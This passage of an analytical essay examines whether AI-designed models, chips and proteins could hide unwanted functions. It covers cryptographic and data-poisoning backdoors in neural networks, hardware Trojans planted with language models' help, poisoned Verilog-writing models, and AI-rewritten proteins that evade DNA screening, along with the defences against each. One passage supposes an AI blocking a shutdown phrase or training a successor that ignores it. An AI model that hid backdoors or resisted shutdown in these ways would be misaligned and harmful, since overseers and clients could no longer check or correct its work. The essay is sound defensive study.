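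If the bank can only try inputs and look at the answers, the company can hide a back door in any model. The method relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input for which the altered model and the original give different answers. Someone who sees a few doctored applications still can't produce another. The xz back door used much the same protection. If the bank can examine the model's internals, however, it may be able to find the part that checks signatures.

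The claim is stronger for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that even if the bank sees all the weights and the training data, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, as long as certain problems that cryptographers rely on are as hard as they appear. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

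But a backdoor that nobody can detect may still be worthless to its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper didn't analyze how well someone could do without the key. In one of its two constructions for fully visible networks, an outsider can efficiently find alterations that work better than the ones the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this. The bank is no safer, because anyone can fool its model, but the company has no secret to sell. Aaronson mentions technical issues in the 2022 paper more generally and thinks further work is needed to clarify what it established.

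### A stronger theorem, with numbers

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to prove that a backdoor can be both hard to detect and valuable to its holder. Their theorem covers networks of any depth that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer combines n input numbers into a much smaller number, m, using a table of random weights from a normal distribution. Training leaves this table unchanged.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they stretch or shrink the distance between any two points only within fixed limits. The distortion, β, is the upper limit divided by the lower one.
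- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as the brightness values of an image.

The holder of the secret can change any input into a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. If the city used such a network to check whether a scanned contract matched the copy on file, the holder could alter the scan and it would still count as a match. The secret determines the alteration, so the holder has less control than the 2022 paper aimed to give the company, which could choose the model's answer.

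The strength of the backdoor compares the holder with everyone else. It is the smallest gap between the outputs of two different inputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the holder ever gets. A strength above 1 means that the secret gives its holder an advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues prove two bounds:

detection advantage ≤ Õ(√(m/n))

strength ≥ Ω̃(2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β))

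The symbols Õ and Ω̃ mean that the bounds leave out constant and logarithmic factors. The detection advantage is the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks. This is the largest possible difference between a test's chance of raising an alarm on a backdoored network and its chance on an honest one, even if the test has unlimited computing power and full access to the weights. The bound on strength assumes that certain lattice problems, on which much modern cryptography depends, are hard to solve.

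If n = 10,000 and m = 100, and we ignore the missing factors, the detection advantage is at most √(100/10,000) = 0.1. If half of all networks were backdoored, the best possible test would be right at most about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The strength is about 10²⁷ divided by the distortion, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000.

An advantage of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, which usually requires the advantage to shrink faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. With m = 100, the network would need 10¹⁴ inputs to bring the advantage down to one in a million. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a simple, fast test, which adds up the squares of the first-layer weights, achieves an advantage of the order of √(m/n), so nobody can improve the guarantee for their method by much. With m = 100 and n = 10,000,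 the total averages 1,000,000 in an honest network and about 999,900 in a backdoored one. It typically varies by about 1,400 between networks, so the test is nearly useless on a single network. If a supplier planted separate backdoors in a thousand networks, however, the average total would be off by more than two standard errors, which would give an investigator some evidence.

Distortion can greatly weaken the guarantee in deep networks. With a common setting of the activation function that Bogdanov and colleagues use, each layer can multiply the distortion by 100. Even if the layers are otherwise ideal, the guaranteed strength is about 10⁷ for a network with ten layers and below 1 for a network with fourteen. The backdoor might still work at that depth, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it outperforms what an outsider can do. A larger ratio of n to m would restore the guarantee.

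Their demonstration used small pictures of clothing, each with 784 input numbers that the first layer reduces to 256. Without constants and logarithms, the detection bound for that network is about 0.57 and the strength bound is below 1, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about it, although the backdoor worked. In separate tests of a single layer with 100 inputs, they estimated a strength of around a billion against the search methods they tried. They acknowledge that the statistical guarantee no longer holds at this strength, and leave open whether an efficient test could detect the backdoor.

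Ordinary language models don't satisfy the constraints, because training changes their first layer and nothing keeps their distortion within set limits. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the models behind today's chatbots contain such backdoors, or that a supplier could add one with the same guarantees.

Honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. An honest network and a backdoored one could in principle have the same weights and differ only in whether somebody knows such a pair. In the sorting program, the concealed function was part of the design. Here, whether there is a concealed function also depends on what somebody learned while making the network, which inspecting the finished network can't show.

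### If the client supplies the random numbers

Bogdanov and colleagues change only how the supplier generates the first layer's random numbers, not the training data or the rest of the training method. One possible defence, which Goldwasser and colleagues had already listed in 2022, is for the client to generate those numbers and require the supplier to use them. Alternatively, the supplier could prove that it drew the numbers fairly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

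Defending against the 2026 backdoor appears to need little computation. The client generates the random table for the first layer itself. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is a million random numbers, which take a fraction of a second to generate. Training doesn't change the first layer, so the client can check that the delivered table matches the one it sent. The supplier would then have to find a useful secret for a table it didn't choose. The theorem already relies on the assumption that this is infeasible, because outsiders could otherwise match the holder of the secret. The protection is inferred from how the backdoor works, and Bogdanov and colleagues don't prove that it makes the client safe.

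Even if the inference is right, it rules out only one kind of backdoor. A supplier could create another kind by corrupting the training data or editing the later weights. To rule those out too, the client would have to verify the whole training run, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving a run correct takes considerably more work than doing it. They also note that verification helps only when the client knows which training method it wants and is paying for computing power. The problem is considerably harder when the supplier provides the expertise. An AI designer would normally choose the method as well as carry it out, so the client would have no agreed procedure to check the run against.

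### Removing what nobody can find

The Unix group that rebuilt Thompson's compiler got rid of a back door without identifying it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that clients can sometimes deliberately remove back doors from trained models in the same way, without identifying them. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

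One of their examples is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so with n = 100 the count returns to 0 after 99. The program gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To add 37 and 45, the client picks a random number, say 81, and uses the program to compute 37 + 81, which gives 18, and 45 − 81, which gives 64. The client then uses it to add 18 and 64, which gives 82. The random number cancels out, so the client gets the sum without ever entering 37 + 45. Each attempt goes wrong about 39 percent of the time because any of the three answers may be wrong. But when n is large, the majority answer from 101 attempts is right about 99 percent of the time.

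An attacker wouldn't scatter errors at random, so the methods for trained models need more care. They replace the suspicious input with several others, each of which looks like an ordinary random input on its own. If the model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs, most of its answers to these must be good, wherever the attacker put the bad ones. An older technique, randomised smoothing, instead tests the model on inputs close to the suspicious one, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting that whole neighbourhood.

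The method aims to produce essentially the same model whether or not the original had a backdoor. The client doesn't need access to the weights, and can check on a modest sample that the model is accurate enough. The attacker may choose both the model and the input to corrupt, which makes this setting more relevant to an AI designer than the game Christiano and colleagues study, where the trigger must be random. However, the attacker must not control the facts the model is supposed to predict.

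Those facts must also follow a pattern simple enough for the method to exploit. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have methods for labels that are close to linear functions, polynomials, or a class that includes shallow decision trees. In the linear case, the client needs no new labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of inputs. But the basic method magnifies small errors. With 10,000 inputs, a client who wants every answer to be within one dollar needs a model accurate to within 1/200,000 of a dollar almost everywhere. If the noise in the true data is harmless, an improved method reduces the magnification to roughly 4,000, ignoring constants.

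Few tasks people would give a superhuman designer are likely to follow such simple patterns. If predicting loan defaults were a nearly linear problem, the bank could probably train its own model. The method is still useful where training from scratch costs much more than cleaning a supplied model. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems. The paper also shows that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about the data.

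Cruder ways of removing backdoors, such as further training or adding random noise to each input, are less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training, and *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors in language models can too. Noise can help if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations to the input are, but an attacker who expects the noise can make larger ones.

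Aaronson is right to separate detecting a backdoor from removing it. He considers a developer who hides a shutdown phrase in an AI model as a safety measure. Even if the model couldn't find the phrase in its own weights, it might surround itself with a program that blocks any shutdown command, or train a successor that doesn't respond to the phrase. Similarly, a client who suspects a design can sometimes limit what the design does without knowing what is in it.

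### Backdoors that enter through training data

An outsider who wants to corrupt a model, such as the dishonest bidder, may only be able to poison its training data, with no access to its weights or random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this attacker can't have the kind of secret that the cryptographic backdoors rely on.

Suppose the attacker supplies examples with and without the trigger, each labelled with the response the model should learn. If training on them succeeds, the model has learned to recognise the trigger, so a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. If the trigger is too complicated for any efficient method to learn, training won't install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the model only through the labels.

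Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together. With a much harder cryptographic secret, both stayed at chance.

This result is consistent with the others because the cryptographic backdoors enter through the random numbers or the weights, and Kaneko excludes both. It also excludes training inputs specially optimised by the attacker. An AI system that trains a model for a client could use any of these routes, so the result applies more to an outsider who poisons the designer's training data than to the designer itself.

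Even against that outsider, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which access to the weights doesn't automatically provide. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an attack. If the trigger is one of 2⁶⁴ possible reference numbers, deliberate attempts will almost certainly miss it, so the city would get its first example only after somebody noticed a rigged bid.

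## How well can a function be hidden in a chip?

A chip begins as text, which can hide a function in much the same ways a program can. Manufacturing then adds physical effects that aren't in the text and makes any flaw permanent.

### From specification to silicon

Engineers start from a specification in ordinary language and translate it into a hardware description language such as Verilog. This register-transfer level (RTL) description specifies which values the chip stores and how they change with each tick of its clock. Software converts the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. A layout then specifies the shape and position of every component and wire, and a factory called a foundry uses the layout to make the chip.

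AI systems now work on both the RTL and the layout. In *Chip-Chat*, Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2023) explored using a language model to write the RTL, and used ChatGPT to help design a working microprocessor. Google has used AlphaChip to position the large blocks in several generations of its AI chips.

Reviewers can read and simulate the RTL, then use equivalence checking to prove that the gates in the netlist compute the same function. Another standard tool works out which circuit a layout would produce and compares it with the netlist. After manufacture, reviewers can measure the chip's timing and power use, or strip away its layers and photograph them. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues compared electron-microscope images of four generations of chips with the layout files and found 37 of 40 deliberate differences. The three they missed were all on the newest chip.

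Most of these checks compare one stage with the one before it. Suppose the city has its sorting program built as a chip, and the RTL contains the line that favours one bidder. The netlist will match the RTL, the layout will match the netlist and the photographs will match the layout. Only comparing the RTL with the specification, which is a page or two of prose, could expose the line.

*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes the limits of formal verification, which proves that a design has stated properties. Formal verification gives strong guarantees when the properties are precise and complete, but proofs take a lot of computation for large circuits, and many methods need a trusted reference design. Checks based on power and timing measurements often need a trusted chip for comparison. When an AI system writes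 the only version of a design, the client has no trusted design or chip to compare it with.

### Small, rare and permanent

A hardware Trojan is a function hidden in a chip. It has a trigger and a payload, which takes effect when the trigger activates it. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts Trojans by their effect: changing what the chip computes, leaking information, stopping the chip from working, or making it slower or less efficient.

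A Trojan can take up a tiny fraction of a chip. A trigger that compares a 64-bit number with a fixed value needs only about a hundred simple gates, while a large modern chip has tens to hundreds of millions. Random tests are no more likely to set off such a trigger in a chip than in a program. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) note in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* that Trojans often activate in only one of 2⁶⁴ states.

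The city could correct its sorting program in an afternoon, but no update can rearrange the gates in a finished chip, so the owner has to replace it. According to *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), manufacturing a corrected version often costs millions of dollars. Replacement may be impossible for chips already in use. After users found an error in the Pentium processor's division circuit in 1994, Intel took a charge of $475 million, mostly for replacements. Software can sometimes avoid using a faulty circuit, but the circuit remains in the chip. The main exception is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose owner can rewire its logic after manufacture.

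### A trigger outside the logic

In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed that a Trojan's trigger can be analog instead of digital logic. They imagined a dishonest foundry that alters a client's layout. To a processor, they added a circuit with a tiny capacitor that gained some charge whenever a nearby wire switched. If the wire switched often enough in a short time, the charge passed a threshold and the circuit gave a program privileges it should not have had. Otherwise the charge leaked away. The team had the chip manufactured and found that the attack worked and that ordinary test programs didn't trigger it.

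Checking the client's own files would not have revealed this Trojan, because the foundry added it afterwards. Simulating an accurate netlist of the altered chip at the logic level would not have shown the Trojan's effect either, however long the simulation ran. A logic simulation treats every wire as either 0 or 1, so it cannot represent charge that builds up gradually.

Unlike a foundry, an AI that produces the layout gives the client the altered file. A tool that compares the layout with the netlist might flag an unexplained capacitor, but an effect produced by ordinary wires running close together would be harder to recognise as deliberate.

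One defence against a dishonest foundry is to have the chip produce a proof of each calculation. According to NYU Tandon's *Hardware security* page, a second chip, made separately by a trusted foundry, only checks those proofs. This should catch a Trojan added during manufacture that changes a result, but not one that only leaks information. The check tests only whether the chip did the calculation it was designed to do, so the city's chip would pass if its design put the favoured bidder first.

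### What students did with general-purpose models

NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, has tested whether AI models can help people plant Trojans. It ran the AI Hardware Attack Challenge over two years at CSAW, its student cybersecurity event. Teams had to use generative AI to add exploitable flaws to open-source designs, including processors and encryption circuits, and demonstrate working attacks. The organisers gave points for subtlety, according to NORDTECH (2024), a technology hub that sponsored the event.

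The results appear in *Lowering the Bar*, by Jason Blocklove, Hammond Pearce and Ramesh Karri, and in a summary on NYU Tandon's *Hammond Pearce* page. Some teams used the models to understand an unfamiliar design and choose where to put the flaw. The most effective entries automated nearly everything, from analysing the code to inserting the Trojan. Their flaws gave unauthorised access to memory, leaked encryption keys or crashed the system under particular conditions. Two undergraduate teams with little knowledge of chip design or security produced flaws that standard scoring systems rated medium to high in severity.

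Brooklyn Eagle's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* (2025) called such Trojans undetectable, but the university called them "hard-to-detect". Severity ratings don't show which description is right, because they measure how much damage a flaw could do. A newer contest, IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* of May 2026, addressed detection more directly. One side used language models to plant Trojans in small circuits, and the other used them to look for the Trojans.

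The students used models that are now at least a year old, so current ones could probably do more. The challenge is evidence that a language model can help write a working Trojan, but not that one would do so unasked, because people chose the goal and asked for the Trojans.

### Would a detector recognise a new kind?

TrojanLoC reports some of the best detection figures. Xiao, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 add a Trojan of each of the four types to about 4,000 clean Verilog designs, producing more than 17,000 altered designs. They removed revealing comments and names. A language model specialised in hardware code then turned each design into a list of numbers, and a simpler program learned to classify the lists. It classified 97 to 99 percent of the test designs correctly. It also ranked individual lines by how suspicious they looked, consistently placing the Trojan's lines in the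 top 3 to 5 percent.

About 80 percent of the test designs contained Trojans, so a program that answered "Trojan" every time would have been right about 80 percent of the time, matching one of the older detectors in the comparison. Judging by its published scores, one typical version of TrojanLoC wrongly flagged about 4 percent of clean designs. If a chip had 1,000 parts and one contained a Trojan, that rate would produce about 40 false alarms alongside the real one. A reviewer would still have far fewer parts to check, about 41 instead of 1,000.

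Because GPT-4.1 wrote every Trojan, the detector may partly have learned patterns typical of that model. Each clean design had up to four altered versions, and the paper doesn't say whether all versions of a design were kept together in either the training set or the test set. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much this choice can affect results. Their 16 netlists came from Trust-Hub, the standard public collection of Trojans, and included several versions of the same few circuits. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of Trojan gates found with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

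| What the detector had not seen in training | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| The individual test gates only | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| The whole test netlist | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Every version of the test circuit | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In circuits with several versions, all but two of 46,628 normal gates shared a name with a gate in another version, so a detector's training data from one version already included most of the next. The versions came from only five underlying circuits, which is too few to estimate how much the detector's performance would drop on other circuits.

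This experiment varied the circuit around the Trojan but not the kind of Trojan, so it answers only part of the question. In *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (2021), Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues had already warned that Trust-Hub covers a very small part of the possible designs for any class of Trojan, and that a trained detector may miss the rest. Popryho and colleagues tested leading detectors on unfamiliar Trojans in industrial-size circuits, and the detectors failed to find them.

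Two results are more encouraging. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on a contest's hidden tests, using hand-written rules about how signals flow through a Trojan. The rules worked even though converting RTL to gates can make a Trojan look very different. But they were looking for the behaviour expected of the contest's Trojans, and a reviewer facing a new kind would not have that advantage. Whitten and colleagues report that their detector, SALTY, which uses much richer information about each gate's surroundings, found 98.5 percent of Trojan gates and cleared 98.1 percent of normal ones, even with whole circuit families withheld. On a chip with 100 million gates, however, wrongly flagging the other 1.9 percent would mean nearly two million false alarms.

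A detector will probably recognise a new Trojan to the extent that the Trojan resembles old ones. Many digital triggers need gates that combine a lot of signals into one signal that is almost never active, and detectors can learn that pattern from any circuit. The Michigan capacitor leaves no such pattern in the netlist. Training a designer to pass a detector would also favour faults that the detector misses, just as training for human approval favours faults that people miss.

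### Repairing a corrupted designer

Chip companies often run specialised models on their own machines to protect trade secrets, but may not know how outside developers trained them. An attacker who poisoned the training data could make such a model write Trojans whenever a request contained certain words. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review, concluded that research on defences lagged behind research on attacks. Two defences from 2026 reduce the problem and work even if nobody knows the trigger words.

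Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026), in *RTLGuard*, train a small "teacher" model on trusted examples, then adjust the suspect model so that its answers and internal activity become more like the teacher's. They tested this on four models they had poisoned, which wrote Trojans in response to 68 to 94 percent of requests containing a trigger. With the best teacher for each model, the rate fell to between 16 and 18 percent. Another AI model judged which designs contained Trojans, and a manual check of some outputs agreed with it more than 90 percent of the time.

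After the repair, about one triggered request in six still produced a Trojan, which is a high rate for chips, since they can't be patched. The poisoning had also made the models worse at ordinary work. CodeV-R1, the strongest of them, fell from 57 to 29 percent on a standard test, and the repair brought it back to only 31. The other three ended up better than they had started. A superhuman designer would have no trusted teacher of similar ability, and CodeV-R1's result suggests that a weaker teacher may not restore the skill that made the designer worth using.

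Yang, Hu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and intervene while it writes. Their method extracts the parts of a request that determine what the circuit must do, such as "8-bit counter", and drops wording about style or quality. It then compares what the model would write next for the full request and for the shortened one. If the two differ sharply, it favours what the model would write for the shortened request. The method cut the average success rate of three known attacks from 89 percent to about 2 percent on one set of tasks and 1 percent on another.

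The method relies on attackers hiding triggers in wording that doesn't affect the circuit's function. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that attackers have practical reasons to do this, but accept that a trigger could be part of the functional requirements. If a designer added Trojans without any trigger in the request, both versions of the request might lead to the same Trojan.

### Chips that nobody understands

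In December 2024, a team from Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras reported in *Nature Communications* that it had designed wireless chips with AI. Such chips guide and combine high-frequency signals using patterns of metal, which engineers usually assemble from familiar shapes. The team trained a neural network to predict how almost any pattern would behave, then searched for patterns that performed well. The resulting patterns look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said that people cannot really understand them, although they can work better than conventional designs.

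Yet the metal patterns offer little room for a hidden trigger. A passive piece of metal responds in proportion to the signal it receives. It has no threshold and no stored number to compare with a secret one. If engineers measure how signals pass between its connections at every relevant frequency, they can calculate its response at those connections to any combination of those frequencies without understanding its shape. They could still miss an effect at a frequency they didn't test, or a signal that the metal radiates. This reasoning also doesn't apply to the transistors attached to the metal. By contrast, people could read every line of the winning programs in the Underhanded C Contest and still miss what the programs did.

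Adrian Thompson's 1996 experiment at the University of Sussex shows how a design can depend on effects that nobody specified. He wanted an FPGA circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, using a hundred of the chip's logic cells and no clock. A program made random changes to candidate circuits, tried each one on the real chip and kept the best. After several thousand rounds it had a working circuit. Thompson found that many of the cells were unnecessary, but the circuit performed worse when he fixed the values of some cells that had no connection leading to the output. These cells were apparently influencing their neighbours through a physical effect missing from the chip's logical description.

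The search that produced Thompson's circuit rewarded correct answers and used whatever physical properties of the chip helped to get them. Nobody had hidden anything, and the circuit had no second function. The Michigan Trojan shows that someone can put the same sort of effect to hostile use, so a reviewer who finds an unexplained physical interaction can't assume it is either malicious or harmless. Thompson's circuit did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, which was enough to reveal that it depended on its location. A client could rule out many such effects in advance by accepting only standard components and clocked logic, but would then have to give up circuits like Thompson's.

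## How well can a function be hidden in a molecule?

Standard components are less reassuring in a protein than in a chip. Proteins, the molecules that carry out most tasks in living cells, are chains of only 20 kinds of amino acid, but the order of the amino acids doesn't show what the chain will do. The chain folds into a shape, and its shape and chemistry determine which other molecules it can stick to or alter. Its effect depends on which of those molecules it meets.

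### Why a formula doesn't state a function

A molecule's effects can't always be learned from its formula alone. Spearmint and caraway both get much of their smell from a molecule called carvone, but from different versions of it. The two versions have the same atoms joined in the same order, but they are mirror images, and receptors in the nose respond to them differently. The same molecule can also affect two animals differently. Theobromine, found in chocolate, is harmless to people in ordinary amounts but can poison dogs, which break it down much more slowly.

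Suppose the city's hospital asks an AI system for a protein that sticks to a virus and stops it from infecting cells. The protein must also not harm patients. A laboratory can test the first requirement by mixing the protein with the virus and some cells. The second covers everything the protein might touch in any patient, including those who are pregnant, have other illnesses or take other medicines.

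The city's engineers could easily run their sorting program on a billion lists, and each run showed exactly what the program did with that list. Nobody has a simulator that does this for a human body. Computers now predict the shapes of many proteins well, but *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues, 2026) explains that flexible regions and conditions inside the cell still limit how often designs succeed in the laboratory. The paper also considers a reliable new function much harder to design than a new shape. To find out what a protein does, someone has to make it and measure it, which takes far longer than running a program.

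This also makes things harder for the designer. An AI system that hides a line in a program can run the program to check that the line works, but without access to a laboratory, it could only predict whether a function hidden in a protein would work. A superhuman designer might predict much better than current systems, but nobody knows how accurate predictions can be without experiments.

### A test of the software that checks DNA orders

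Researchers who want a protein often order DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies use screening software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and dangerous viruses. An expert then reviews close matches. This method relies on the assumption that a dangerous protein will resemble a known one.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, using openly available AI tools to rewrite hazardous proteins so that the sequences changed but the function might remain. They produced about 76,000 digital designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening software flagged nearly all the originals but missed many of the rewritten versions. The researchers worked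 with the software's developers to update it, and detection improved greatly.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the updated screening tools detected an average of 97 percent of the rewritten proteins that computer measures rated more likely to work like the originals. News reports often give the figure without saying that it is an average across tools or that it covers only these proteins. One tool may do considerably worse than the average. For example, if three tools caught everything and a fourth caught 88 percent, the average would still be 97 percent. The figure also doesn't measure how often the software flags harmless orders.

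Nobody made the rewritten proteins, so their function was only predicted. Some designs that the software missed may do nothing, and some that the computer measures rated unlikely to work might be dangerous. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, pointed out that the researchers had not considered whether anyone could make the proteins in useful amounts. He still thought people should take the risk seriously.

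Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of the same researchers, then measured function in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* found that a rewritten protein with nearly the same predicted shape as the original did not necessarily keep its activity. The team concluded that AI tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it kept working and escaped detection. Another version of the abstract, *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, limits this conclusion to tools in common use in early 2024, when the study began. The result is reassuring about those tools, but they are now more than two years old.

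### Shorter pieces and weaker resemblance

Laboratories often order DNA in short pieces and join them later, so screening software also has to recognise parts of a hazardous sequence. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four updated tools on about 700,000 fragments from 5,505 hazardous sequences, nearly all of them rewritten by AI. They also included about 170,000 fragments from 1,036 harmless sequences. US guidance from 2024 called for screening tools that could recognise pieces of 200 DNA letters, and recommended lowering that to 50 letters by October 2026.

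Without further changes, the tools from two providers reliably detected rewritten proteins from pieces of 50 letters, which encode only about 16 amino acids. A third provider's tool missed more as the pieces became shorter, and the fourth's flagged too many harmless sequences, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers counted a protein as detected if the software flagged at least one of its pieces, which makes sense for a company deciding whether to examine an order.

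They scored the tools with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed hazards and false alarms. It is 1 for a perfect tool and about 0 for one that guesses. At 50 letters, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so the choice of tool matters a good deal to a DNA company. If half the sequences were hazardous and a tool made both kinds of error equally often, a score of 0.5 would mean that it was right 75 percent of the time, and 0.8 would mean 90 percent.

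The proteins in this test were also relatively easy to detect, because Wittmann and colleagues included a rewritten protein only if at least three of the four tools in the earlier study had flagged it when it was whole. The results show that the tools can still recognise such proteins in pieces, but provide little evidence about the proteins they had already missed.

Detection by all four screening tools fell as the fragments became less similar to the natural sequence. Current design tools seem largely unable to make working proteins different enough to evade the updated software, and Wittmann and colleagues consider it effective against the widely used design tools. They expect it to become ineffective if better tools overcome that limit. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly predicts that progress in protein design will gradually undermine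 such screening. The 97 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how well screening would work against a superhuman designer.

### Screening by predicted function

An alternative is to predict what a protein does and flag dangerous functions, whatever the sequence looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is feasible because working proteins are so unusual. A chain of 75 amino acids has 20⁷⁵ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷, and fewer than one in 100 billion may perform even a simple binding task. Those that do must meet physical and chemical requirements, and an AI model can learn the patterns these requirements produce.

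Abel and colleagues propose starting with a question narrower than "What does this protein do?" A small specialised model would consider one harmful function at a time and judge whether it could confidently rule that function out. If it found the function likely, a person would review the order. Uncertain cases would also go to review instead of being approved, which puts the burden of proof in the right place. The work would begin with protein toxins, which researchers understand relatively well, and then move on to the proteins that viruses use to enter cells.

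To screen designs by predicted function, experts would have to agree on which functions are dangerous enough to flag. Most of the available data come from natural proteins and their close variants, so nobody knows how well the predictions hold for very different or deliberately misleading designs. Short sequences also carry little information about function. Wittmann and colleagues reported in July 2026 that no such system was ready for use. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that current predictive filters can't reliably flag even known biological threats. It recommends putting more effort into rapid laboratory testing and the ability to respond after a threat appears.

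Laboratory tests of activity avoid some of these problems because they measure what a protein does. Brackmann and colleagues note that such tests can detect a toxin with an unfamiliar sequence, provided it acts in much the same way as a known one. They also suggest treating an unfamiliar sequence as a reason to examine an order more closely. That would work well while such orders are rare, but less well once AI-designed proteins become common.

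### Functions that are on no list

In these experiments, people chose the hazardous proteins and directed the AI tools, and the reviewers knew which hazards they were looking for. The hospital, by contrast, wants a protein for its patients and worries that it might also do something nobody requested. That second function might not resemble anything on a list of toxins. For example, it might be an unwanted effect on one human protein that harms only some patients. Software that searches for known hazards, whether by comparing sequences or predicting functions, could correctly find none in such a protein.

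The experiments show that a reviewer can't judge a protein's function by how familiar its sequence looks, but not that an AI system can build a useful protein with a second function that stays inactive during testing. That seems considerably harder than changing a protein's sequence while keeping one existing function, and the tools of early 2024 couldn't reliably do even that.

Help Net Security's *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind puts a hidden signature into the amino acid sequences of designed proteins. In laboratory tests against three targets, the marked proteins were as likely to bind as unmarked ones, and bound as strongly. A protein can therefore carry extra information without a measurable loss of binding. But the signature only has to be readable in the sequence and doesn't have to do anything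 in the body, so the tests are not evidence that a second biological function would be as easy to hide.

DeepMind intends the watermark as a defence that would let a DNA company recognise when an unfamiliar sequence came from a trusted AI model with safeguards. Making the mark resistant to deliberate tampering is still an unsolved problem. The watermark is useful when the company distrusts the customer, but it wouldn't help the hospital, which already knows which AI system designed its protein and wants to know whether that system's work is safe.

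### What staged testing can find

The hospital's best protection is that medicines are tested in laboratories, then in animals, then in small groups of people and finally in larger ones. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, a review, warns that new designs can be toxic, act on unintended targets or provoke immune reactions, and calls for thorough checks before anyone puts them into a living body. Most of this testing doesn't require an explanation of how the protein works. Researchers can see that a patient's liver is failing without knowing why, so staged testing can reveal harms that nobody has listed, as long as they appear during the test.

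Each stage limits how many people the next one puts at risk, but passing one stage doesn't guarantee safety in the next. In 2006, six volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat immune diseases and leukaemia. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times higher. Within hours, all six had a violent immune reaction, and they needed intensive care. Researchers later found that a type of immune cell carries the antibody's target in people but not in the monkeys. The trial exposed the danger after six people had taken the drug, rather than thousands. European guidance now recommends giving a new drug to the first volunteers one at a time.

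Even the largest drug trials can miss rare effects. The last trial stage before approval typically involves 300 to 3,000 people. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 percent chance of producing no cases. If no cases appear, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that the drug harms fewer than about one patient in 1,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would harm about 100 of the first million people to take it. A trial of a few thousand people is also far smaller than the set of a trillion tests that failed to find the trigger in the sorting program.

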